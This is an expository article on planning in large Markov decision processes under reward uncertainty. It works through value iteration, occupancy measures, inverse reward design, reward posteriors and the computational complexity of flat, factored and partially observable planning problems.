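# Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes: Why Exact Solutions Are Out of Reach and What That Means for Agents Unsure of Their Reward

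## What planning under an uncertain reward involves

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice. At each step, an agent observes the current state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves, partly by chance, to a new state. Planning in an MDP means working out which action to take in every state to maximize the total reward. Operations researchers, economists, control engineers and AI researchers all use the model, and Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, treat most sequential decision problems as MDPs.

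Ordinary planning starts from a known reward function. In practice, people have to write that function down or infer it from behaviour, and they often get it partly wrong. An agent that is unsure of its reward can plan cautiously, for example by choosing a course of action that gives acceptable results under every reward function it considers plausible. But every cautious method involves solving a planning problem, and exact planning is out of reach for many large problems. The difficulty can come from the size of the problem, the form of the reward function, or the rule the agent uses to weigh candidate rewards against each other. People often confuse these sources of difficulty, though they have different remedies.

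### The model and the Bellman backup

An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, this is a property of the model, not of the world. If earlier history matters, the modeller can include it in the state, which increases the number of states.

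The running example is an office robot that fetches mail, delivers coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its situation: its location (five possibilities), the laboratory's tidiness (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. These give 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 states, and ten more yes-or-no facts would increase the total to 409,600.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

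$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. In a finite MDP with a known reward, some policy that looks only at the current state and never randomises is optimal from every starting state, so policies that use the whole history can do no better. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard proof.

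The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. To find the best achievable values, most exact algorithms rely on one operation, the Bellman backup, which replaces an old estimate of a state's value with a better one:

$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{\text{old}}(s') \Big]$$

A three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes shows it at work. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and to a bad state with probability 0.2, while action 2 swaps those odds. (He leaves the probability as a parameter; 0.8 is a convenient choice.) Leaving the good state pays 1, nothing else pays anything, and both states lead back to the start. Suppose the current estimates are 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The backup at the start state compares

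- action 1: 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72
- action 2: 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.18

and keeps 0.72. That is still far too low, because the estimates for the good and bad states ignore everything that happens after the return to the start. Repeated sweeps over all three states correct this. The values settle at about 3.79 for the start, 4.41 for the good state and 3.41 for the bad one, and there a further backup changes nothing. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so 22 sweeps cut it to less than a tenth. A sweep takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations.

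### Occupancy: where a policy spends its time

A value function describes a policy by what it earns from each state. The occupancy measure describes the same policy by where it goes. It is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

In the three-state example, a policy that always takes action 1 at the start has an occupancy of about 5.26 in the start state, 3.79 in the good state and 0.95 in the bad one. These sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, as they do for any policy.

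Not every list of nonnegative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The time spent in a state has to match the flow into it, from the starting distribution and from other states:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'$$

For the good state, the equation is 3.79 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.26. These flow constraints are also sufficient, meaning that any nonnegative numbers that satisfy them are the occupancies of some policy. That policy takes each action with probability equal to its share of the state's occupancy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \mu(s,a) / \sum_b \mu(s,b)$, and can act arbitrarily in states with no occupancy. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing a nonnegative solution to a set of linear equations.

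The expected return is then occupancy times reward, added up:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

In the example, only the good state gives a reward, so the return is 3.79 × 1, the same figure the backups gave. This expression is linear in $r$. The occupancy depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward, so an agent can evaluate one policy under a hundred candidate reward functions by computing its occupancy once and taking a hundred weighted sums. This shortcut doesn't work for uncertain transitions, because changing $P$ changes the flow constraints. According to Grand-Clément, this difference is why planning against uncertain rewards needs much weaker assumptions than planning against uncertain transitions.

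### Why an agent might have several reward functions

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes upon lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava no sensible value, so a robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight into it.

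In the gridworld version of Alice's story, the training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 5% lava. Because the training maps contain no lava, a reward function with a heavy lava penalty and one with no penalty would produce the same driving on them. Alice could not have discovered the difference between the reward she wrote and the reward she meant by testing on those maps, however carefully she did it. An agent that knows where its reward function came from has reason to think either reward could be the intended one. Inferring the intended reward from the written one is called inverse reward design.

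Demonstrations can also fail to identify a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state MDP in which at least three reward functions, each with its high value in a different state, explain the same expert's behaviour. They conclude that the sensible output is a probability distribution over reward functions. Once updated on the evidence, this distribution is called a reward posterior.

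A small invented example shows how an agent might use a posterior over reward functions. A robot has three routes to its target, and the area contains two kinds of ground, X and Y, that the robot's designer never mentioned. The robot's posterior assigns probability 0.1 to X being harmful (H1), 0.2 to Y being harmful (H2), and 0.7 to neither being harmful (H3).

| | Return under H1 (0.1) | Return under H2 (0.2) | Return under H3 (0.7) | Expected return |
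|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A: crosses X, skirts Y | 0 | 6 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Route B: crosses Y | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Route C: avoids both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

### Why expected return ignores the uncertainty

The obvious policy is to maximise expected return over the posterior. Route A's expected return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, which is higher than that of the other two routes. So the robot crosses X, even though it could take a route that avoids both kinds of ground.

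This is no accident of the numbers. Write $\bar r$ for the mean reward function, which assigns to each state and action the average of the rewards that the hypotheses assign to it. Because return is linear in reward, the average passes straight through the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[J_r(\pi)\big] = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] = J_{\bar r}(\pi)$$

The left side is the objective of an agent with a posterior over reward functions, and the right side is the objective in an ordinary MDP with one known reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved the equivalence for finite MDPs. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended it to infinite state spaces, provided that returns stay bounded and some technical conditions hold. An agent that cares only about expected return can therefore average its reward functions over the posterior and use an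 existing planner.

Maximising expected return does not make a planner cautious. Ground that certainly gives a reward of −1 per step has the same mean as ground that gives −10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so the planner treats them identically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues abandoned expected return because it would have discarded the uncertainty that their method computed. Minimising the average shortfall from the best route under each hypothesis produces the same ranking, because that benchmark averages 9.2 whatever the robot does. The average shortfalls are 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 6.2 for C.

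The size of a possible harm still matters because it affects the mean return. Route B would have a higher mean than Route A only if A's return under H1 fell below −2. Route C would have the highest mean only if A returned less than −52 under H1 and B returned less than −25 under H2.

Route A is therefore defensible if the returns really measure how good each outcome is and the probabilities are sound, because 8.2 is better than 8.0. The case for caution has to rest on doubt about the returns or the probabilities. The probability of 0.1 came from a model of how designers make mistakes, and the 0 for crossing harmful ground may stand for a wrecked robot that never drives again. A planner with such doubts can rank routes by their worst case (maximin), which selects Route C, or by their average over a stated worst fraction of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

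The equivalence also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If it cannot see its rewards, it can guarantee itself a discounted return of only 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it can see them, it can try one action at random and then keep to the better one, for an expected return of 9.5. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent has a fixed chance of learning the true reward at each step, and the best policy balances the mean reward against the ability to do well later under the true reward. Maximising the mean reward alone becomes optimal again only in the limit as the expected wait to learn the true reward goes to infinity.

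### The steps of the task

Someone producing or judging a cautious plan first estimates how much computation an exact plan would need, including any that the form of the reward adds. If that is too much, they choose an approximate planner, meaning any method that returns a policy or an action without guaranteeing that it is optimal. They then infer which reward functions are plausible, pick a criterion for trading them off, compute a policy by that criterion, and test the result.

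### What the complexity classes mean

Estimating how much computation planning requires takes some terms from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of its input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents membership in P as the field's formal criterion of feasibility. Planning becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether some policy achieves at least a given return.

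NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares them to jigsaw puzzles, which may take a painstaking search to assemble, though anyone can see whether a finished one is right. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, or equivalently that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The question was still open late in 2026, when NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic had published a machine-checked proof of a related algebraic conjecture, but that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof.

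PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many planning problems are in PSPACE because a program can explore an enormous tree of possible futures one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each. PSPACE includes all of NP. EXP, which allows time exponential in a polynomial of the input length, includes all of PSPACE and may be larger. P and EXP provably differ, so a problem as hard as anything in EXP has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems, that conclusion depends on the unproved assumptions that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, respectively. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the length of its description, whether this is proved or follows from one of these assumptions.

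Inferring that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time requires a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though people often use "NP-hard" as if it meant "takes exponential time". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* describe the hypothesis as widely believed but open. Twyman, a non-expert, reports in the newsletter *Another AI Breakthrough* that OpenAI has claimed an algorithm that would refute it, and that the claim is still under review.

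In planning, the "length of its description" depends on how the MDP is described. A flat MDP is described by listing every state, so an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states is also polynomial in the length of the input. A factored MDP, such as the office robot's, is described by listing features. Ten extra yes-or-no features add only ten entries to that list but multiply the number of states by 1,024, so the same algorithm can take time exponential in the length of the input.

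All these classes concern the worst case. Loyola Marymount University's *Complexity Theory* notes define running time as the maximum number of steps over all inputs of a given size. A hardness result is about how that maximum grows, and it rules out a fast planner that is right on every input. Individual inputs can still be easy. A jigsaw with a clear picture goes together quickly, and a laptop can plan for the 400-state office robot whatever class the general problem falls into. Average-case measures require an assumption about which inputs turn up, and few people with a planning problem can defend one, though such measures might seem more useful to someone with a single problem to solve. A problem in P can still take a lot of computation. By the $|S|^2|A|$ count, one sweep of backups for the enlarged office robot, with its 409,600 states and seven actions, takes about a trillion operations.

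## Estimating what an exact plan would cost

The first step is to count states and actions, as for the office robot. A feature belongs in the count if it affects what happens next or the agent's reward, including any record of earlier events on which the reward depends. The second step is to determine whether the model is flat or factored, and whether the agent can see the state. The table then gives the worst-case complexity. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

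| Model | Cost of an exact plan |
|---|---|
| Flat, state visible | Polynomial time (P-complete) |
| Factored, state visible, plans of polynomial length | PSPACE-complete |
| Factored, state visible, plans of any length | EXP-complete |
| Flat, no observations, finite horizon | NP-complete |
| Flat, state partly hidden, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Flat, state partly hidden, infinite horizon | Undecidable |

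A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly on every input, however long it runs. For combinations missing from the table, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies finite-horizon planning by type of policy and type of description. Its classes range from problems that parallelise very well to problems that can require exponential space.

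### Flat problems

Value iteration repeats sweeps of Bellman backups until the values barely change. For a problem with 10,000 states and 4 actions, one sweep takes about 10,000² × 4 = 4 × 10⁸ operations. With a discount factor of 0.95, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most 0.95. Since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01, 90 sweeps reduce the error to less than 1% of its starting size. The total is 3.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 36 seconds at a billion operations per second. An agent computing the best policy for each of 100 candidate reward functions would repeat this calculation 100 times.

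Small errors in the value estimates can lead to a much larger loss in the policy's return. If the estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the optimal values and the agent takes whichever action looks best by them, it loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in return compared with the optimum, by a bound in Grand-Clément's notes. At $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 38 times $\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 20. Starting from estimates of zero, 90 sweeps reduce the error in the values to at most 0.2, but the bound on the policy's loss is still 7.6. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.2 takes 161 sweeps.

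The discount factor matters as much as the number of states. Cutting value iteration's error to 1% takes 459 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 4,600 at $\gamma = 0.999$. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) gives a three-state example that needs that many. The agent can incur a cost of $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the first option has a total discounted cost of 18.05 and the second 19. But early sweeps count only the first few steps, so they underestimate the cost of the second option, and value iteration keeps selecting it for almost 60 sweeps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it does so for about 460.

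Policy iteration computes the exact values of the current policy, switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until no action changes. Computing the values means solving a system of linear equations, one per state, which takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations. Here that is 10¹² operations, about 28 times as many as the entire 90-sweep run. Modified policy iteration instead approximates the values with a few sweeps under the current policy.

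Unlike value iteration, policy iteration ends with an exactly optimal policy, and the number of iterations it needs can be bounded. The loss of an action in a state is the value given up by taking it once and acting optimally afterward. A policy's largest loss is at most its largest shortfall from the optimal value. That shortfall is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest loss, because discounted losses add up over time. Grand-Clément proves that each iteration multiplies the bound on the shortfall by $\gamma$. After $k$ iterations, every remaining loss is therefore at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest loss at the start.

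At $\gamma = 0.95$ that multiple drops below 1 after 59 iterations, and the state-action pair responsible for the largest original loss can never reappear in the policy. So every 59 iterations eliminate at least one suboptimal state-action pair. There are at most 10,000 × 3 such pairs, so policy iteration takes at most about 1.8 million iterations. This limit depends on the number of states, the number of actions and the discount factor, but not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Computer scientists call such a bound strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. Grand-Clément refers to Ye and Scherrer for refined analyses of policy iteration.

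The guarantee depends on updating all the states together. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe a family of problems, due to Melekopoglou and Condon, on which policy iteration is exponentially slow if it changes only the lowest-numbered improvable state each time. In these problems, a chain of decision states leads to an exit with a cost of 1, and the optimal policy differs from the starting policy in only one state near the end of the chain. With $N$ states in total, the one-at-a-time version goes through $2^{N/2-2}$ policies before it makes that change. For 100 states this is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ policies, and changing the discount factor does not reduce the number.

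Linear programming is the third exact method. One form of the program has a variable for the value of each state, and its dual has a variable for the occupancy of each state and action, subject to the flow constraints. Known algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size and in the number of digits in their coefficients, even when the discount factor is very close to 1. Littman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the algorithms with this guarantee were too slow for most MDPs. At the time, people more often used the simplex method, which was usually fast but took exponential time in the worst case.

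More processors can speed up each sweep, because every backup uses only the old estimates, but the sweeps still have to run one after another. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in flat MDPs is P-complete. If a highly parallel algorithm could solve all of these planning problems, every problem in P would have one, which most researchers doubt.

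The proof turns a circuit into an MDP. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates fed with fixed 0s and 1s, and computing its output is a standard P-complete problem. In the version in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011), each gate becomes a state. The agent starts at the output gate and moves backwards along the wires. At an OR gate it chooses which input to visit, and at an AND gate it moves to a random input, with equal probability. It earns a reward if it ends at an input fixed at 1.

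For the circuit (x OR y) AND z, with x = 0 and y = z = 1, a coin flip decides whether the agent goes to z, which gives the reward, or to the OR gate, where the agent picks y and also gets the reward. The reward is certain exactly when the circuit outputs 1. If z were 0, the agent would miss the reward half the time. An extra bit in the state handles NOT gates. The coin flips seem to matter, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that MDPs without chance can be solved very fast in parallel.

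### Factored problems

A factored model describes how each variable changes. In a toy problem from Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, digging on a beach produces a moat with probability 1/2, and building a sandcastle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. With two variables, this description is little shorter than a list of the four states, but the difference grows quickly with the number of variables. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) gives an example with ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence can describe this problem, but a flat model of it needs about 10.5 million transition probabilities.

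Forty yes-or-no variables give 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 × 10¹², states. A table with one eight-byte value per state takes 8.8 terabytes. With four actions, a sweep that takes $|S|^2|A|$ operations needs 4.8 × 10²⁴ of them, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁵ per second about 150 years. If each action leads to only ten possible next states, a sweep takes 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, and a large computer could finish 90 such sweeps. But each additional variable doubles the work, and at 80 variables no computer could store the table.

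These figures only show that enumerating states is infeasible. An algorithm might instead work directly on the short description, but complexity results limit how well any such algorithm can do. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report from their earlier papers that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every factored MDP, whether or not P equals NP.

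The reason is that a small factored MDP can represent an enormous computation. A computation that runs for exponentially many steps corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many gates, but the wiring is so regular that a small circuit can take a gate's number and output the gate's type and its neighbours' numbers. Lusena and colleagues store the current gate's number in binary in the MDP's variables, so 40 variables can address 1.1 × 10¹² gates. The transition rules run the small circuit to find the next gate. As before, the agent chooses at OR gates and a coin flip decides at AND gates. Solving this MDP exactly would therefore give the result of the exponentially long computation.

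Getting within a fixed amount of the optimal return is also EXP-hard. The proof uses rewards too large to write out in full, so the model instead computes any digit of them on request. We can therefore conclude little from it about problems with ordinary rewards.

The EXP result also relies on plans that run for exponentially many steps. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove their results for reaching a goal, and they warn that extending them to discounted return may require discount factors exponentially close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, everything after the 90th step gets less than 1% of the total weight. For most people who use a moderate discount factor and can tolerate small errors, the relevant problem is planning over polynomially many steps, which is PSPACE-complete.

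This case is hard because choice and chance alternate. In one game on a logical formula, the agent sets the first variable, a coin sets the second, the agent sets the third, and so on. The agent wins if the finished assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether it can win more than half the time is a PSPACE-complete problem called stochastic satisfiability. A factored MDP can represent the game with one state variable for each variable of the formula, plus a counter and a reward at the end. The agent sees everything that has happened, and the game lasts only as many moves as there are variables, but the right first move may depend on exponentially many continuations.

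Judging a proposed policy is easier than finding one, but computing its exact return is still hard. Liberatore shows that deciding whether a compactly written policy exceeds a given return is complete for PP, a class whose typical problem is to determine whether at least half of all truth assignments satisfy a formula. The difficulty is in summing exactly over exponentially many possible histories. Simulation avoids this because sampling the next state from a factored model takes little computation. If returns lie between 0 and 20, the average of 10,000 simulated runs has a standard error of at most 0.1. That is accurate enough for most comparisons, though the runs can miss rare disasters.

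### Policies too large to write down

Liberatore shows that an optimal policy may have no compact form, so even one very long computation done in advance may not produce a policy that a robot can then use with little computation. This doesn't follow from the hardness of planning because, as he points out, even an undecidable question can have a single-bit answer.

In his construction, chance first writes out a random logical formula over $n$ variables, and the formula becomes part of the state. The agent declares it satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Chance then picks a random truth assignment. A declaration of "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A declaration of "satisfiable" pays $2^{n+1}$ if the assignment happens to satisfy the formula and 1 otherwise. With ten variables and a formula that exactly one assignment satisfies, the expected payment for "satisfiable" is

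$$\tfrac{1}{1024} \times 2048 + \tfrac{1023}{1024} \times 1 \approx 3.0$$

If no assignment satisfies the formula, it is 1. The optimal action is therefore "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

All formulas over $n$ variables arise in the same MDP, so a compact policy that gave its actions quickly could solve every satisfiability problem of that size. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and complexity theorists think such policies don't exist, since they would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes built on top of NP, to its second level. The argument requires the policy to be fast as well as compact, because "try every assignment" is a short description of an optimal policy but takes exponential time to follow.

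The result is about exact optimality in every state, and near-optimality is trivial for this MDP. Liberatore's random formulas have $(2n)^3$ clauses, or 8,000 for ten variables, and a given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so hardly any of the formulas are satisfiable. A policy that always declares "unsatisfiable" is maximally compact, and its expected return falls short of the optimum by far too little to measure. The theorem therefore shows that not every factored MDP has a compact optimal policy, but it gives no reason to expect that good compact policies are rare.

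### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not identify the state, so it has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over states. An agent that gets evidence about its reward while it acts faces a POMDP in which the true reward function is part of the hidden state.

Hidden state makes even small flat models hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon planning in a flat POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. They also showed that, even after any amount of computation in advance, an agent most likely couldn't follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step. With an infinite horizon, deciding whether some policy achieves a given return is undecidable, a result that Lusena and colleagues credit to Madani, Hanks and Condon.

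Lusena and colleagues show that finding a policy guaranteed to earn some fixed fraction of the optimal return is also mostly infeasible. For policies without memory, their argument turns a logical formula into a decision process with one state for each appearance of a variable. The agent sees the variable's name but not where it is in the formula, so a policy without memory has to give the variable the same value every time. The agent moves through the formula and succeeds if those values satisfy it, and fails otherwise.

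Now suppose the reward is 1 for failure and 20 for success, and a fast algorithm always finds a policy worth at least 10% of the optimum. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimum is 20, so the algorithm's policy must have a value of at least 2. Only a satisfying policy has a value above 1, so the algorithm must have found one and thereby solved the formula. The same argument rules out any other fixed percentage if the reward for success is large enough. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of the optimum for policies without memory, or even a policy at least as good as the average one.

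If policies can use the whole history of observations, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best finite-horizon return to within a fixed fraction only if P equals PSPACE. If the objective is long-run average reward over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can approximate the best value, however long it runs. Discounted problems are easier because rewards in the distant future hardly count. An algorithm can stop once it has verified that a policy is close enough to optimal, though this may take exponential time.

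Lusena and colleagues note that fast algorithms may still find near-optimal policies for many POMDPs, though none can guarantee this for every POMDP. Limiting the ambiguity of observations can restore a guarantee. They cite work by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko on POMDPs in which each observation is compatible with at most a fixed number of states and the return is the probability of reaching a goal. For those problems, an algorithm can approximate the optimal policy to within a fixed additive error.

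### What structure can save

These results all concern the worst case, so the last step in the estimate is to look for structure that makes the specific problem easier.

Sparse transitions make flat models faster to solve. If each action leads to at most ten states, a sweep over the 10,000-state problem takes 4 × 10⁵ operations instead of 4 × 10⁸. A factored model can remain intractable even when each variable depends on only a few others. In the EXP-hardness construction, the rule for each variable has at most six inputs. Over many steps, local influences spread until the value of a state depends on all the variables together. Sparse dependencies save much more when the variables form separate groups that never interact. Four independent groups of ten variables can be planned for as four problems of 1,024 states each, provided that the reward is a sum over the groups and the agent can act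 on all of them at once. If it can act on only one group at a time, it has to choose between them at each step, so the problems can't be solved separately.

A known starting state can also shrink the problem. If a building has 40 switches but the robot can reach only ten of them, at most 1,024 settings can occur, and the planner can ignore the rest. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe an algorithm, real-time dynamic programming, that uses this idea and can find an optimal policy without necessarily considering every state. Knowing the starting state stops helping when random events can change any part of the state. If each of 40 lights may fail at any moment, every combination of failures is reachable in a single step. A planner can leave out the unlikely combinations, but it is then no longer exact, and an early method that did this came with no bound on its error.

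Symmetry gives the largest reductions in the number of states. If 40 coins are interchangeable, the planner only needs to track the number of heads, which reduces 1.1 × 10¹² states to 41. The reduction depends on the reward as well as the transitions. If the reward depends on one particular coin, the planner has to track that coin separately, and there are 80 states. If every coin has a different value, the planner needs all 2⁴⁰ states. An agent with several candidate reward functions can plan for each one separately and use whatever symmetry that candidate has. To compare all the candidates within one reduced model, it can merge only states that are equivalent under every candidate, so a single candidate that gives each coin a different value prevents the reduction.

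## Checking what the reward function adds to the cost

In a flat MDP, even an irregular reward function adds almost nothing to the computation needed for an exact plan. Each Bellman backup looks up only one reward per action. For the problem with 10,000 states and 4 actions, the reward table has 40,000 entries, compared with 4 × 10⁸ in the transition table. Value iteration would need the same 90 sweeps to cut its error to 1% even if the rewards were random.

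The reward function adds substantial computation when a planner cannot work from such a table. The reward may depend on earlier events as well as the current state. A reward given by a short formula over many variables may lead to a value function that has no short form. If the reward comes from a neural network, a planner can evaluate it at any state but may find no structure in it to exploit.

### Rewards that depend on the past

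Suppose a robot moves on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 items, and each item gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot reaches it and nothing afterwards. The reward then depends on which items the robot has already reached, as well as on its square. The usual remedy is state augmentation, which adds to the state whatever facts about the past the reward depends on. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* that a reward for the first achievement of a goal takes one extra bit. Twenty items take 20 bits, so the grid grows from 100 states to 100 × 2²⁰, or about 105 million.

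A computer can still solve this problem exactly. If each of the four moves leads to only one square, a sweep takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations, the same as for the flat problem with 10,000 states. But each additional item doubles the work, and with 40 items there are 1.1 × 10¹⁴ states.

No algorithm can avoid this growth on every problem unless P equals NP. The proof uses Hamiltonian paths, which visit every site in a network exactly once. Deciding whether a network of $n$ sites has such a path is a standard NP-complete problem. In the planning version, the states are the sites and the actions are moves along the links. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it visits each site, including the one where it starts, and makes $n-1$ moves. It therefore makes $n$ visits in all and earns a return of $n$ only if it never repeats a site. A return of $n$ is possible from some starting site exactly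 when the network has a Hamiltonian path, so an exact planner could decide whether one exists by trying every starting site.

Four sites in a row allow a return of 4. If three outer sites connect only to a central one, the agent must pass through the centre twice and earns at most 3. These problems have only $n$ states and no chance events, and ordinary backups would solve them in polynomial time if the sites gave reward on every visit, so the hardness comes entirely from the reward. Discounting does not remove the hardness, because a return of $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}$ still requires a new site at every step.

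How much memory a reward needs depends on its exact wording. Thiébaux and colleagues write rewards in temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of states. A reward for "the alarm was on exactly 8 steps ago" requires a record of the last 8 steps, which multiplies the number of states by up to 256. A reward for "the alarm is on now and was off for the last 8 steps" requires only the time since the alarm was last on, which has nine relevant values. Some rewards need memory that grows without limit. Rewarding an agent for taking equal numbers of steps left and right requires tracking the difference between the two, which can take 201 values over 100 steps.

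Programs can translate temporal-logic rewards into an ordinary MDP. Producing the smallest possible MDP can take space exponential in the length of the formula, before any planning starts. A quicker translation adds one variable for each part of the formula that refers to the past. This translation suits planners that work on the variables directly, because they can discard a variable once they find that a good policy never produces the situation it tracks. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) notes that existing methods cannot handle history-dependent rewards without such a translation. The possible exception is Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures from the current state.

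### Short rewards with long value functions

Planners for factored MDPs save work by writing the value function compactly, but a compact reward does not guarantee a compact value function. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) describes an administrator maintaining a ring of computers. At each step, she earns money for every working machine and can reboot one machine. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one machine. But a failed machine makes the next one in the ring more likely to fail, so the reward from one machine at later steps also depends on the state of other machines now.

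In the version with four machines, a working machine has a 0.95 chance of working at the next step if the machine before it works, and 0.475 if that machine has failed. When both machines work at the start and no machine is rebooted, the later one has a 0.88 chance of still working after two steps if the machine two places before it also works at the start, and 0.67 if that machine has failed. Each further step brings in another machine, until the expected income from one machine depends on the whole ring. An exact value function may then need a separate entry for every combination of working and failed machines, but an approximation can be far shorter. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) reports that, for a ring of four computers that rarely fail, a value function with one term per computer is enough for a close-to-optimal policy.

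Reward terms can interact even if the machines do not, because the agent must choose which machine to act on next. For example, an agent might manage 40 unconnected machines and be able to reboot one per step. If only the first machine contributes reward, the value function has two entries, and the best policy is to reboot that machine whenever it fails. If all 40 contribute different amounts, a planner may have to distinguish all 2⁴⁰ combinations of working and failed machines.

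This matters for an agent that averages its candidate rewards. Suppose it has 40 candidates, each of which gives reward for a different machine. Planning for any one candidate is trivial, but the mean gives reward for all 40 machines, and planning for it can be much harder than solving the 40 separate problems combined.

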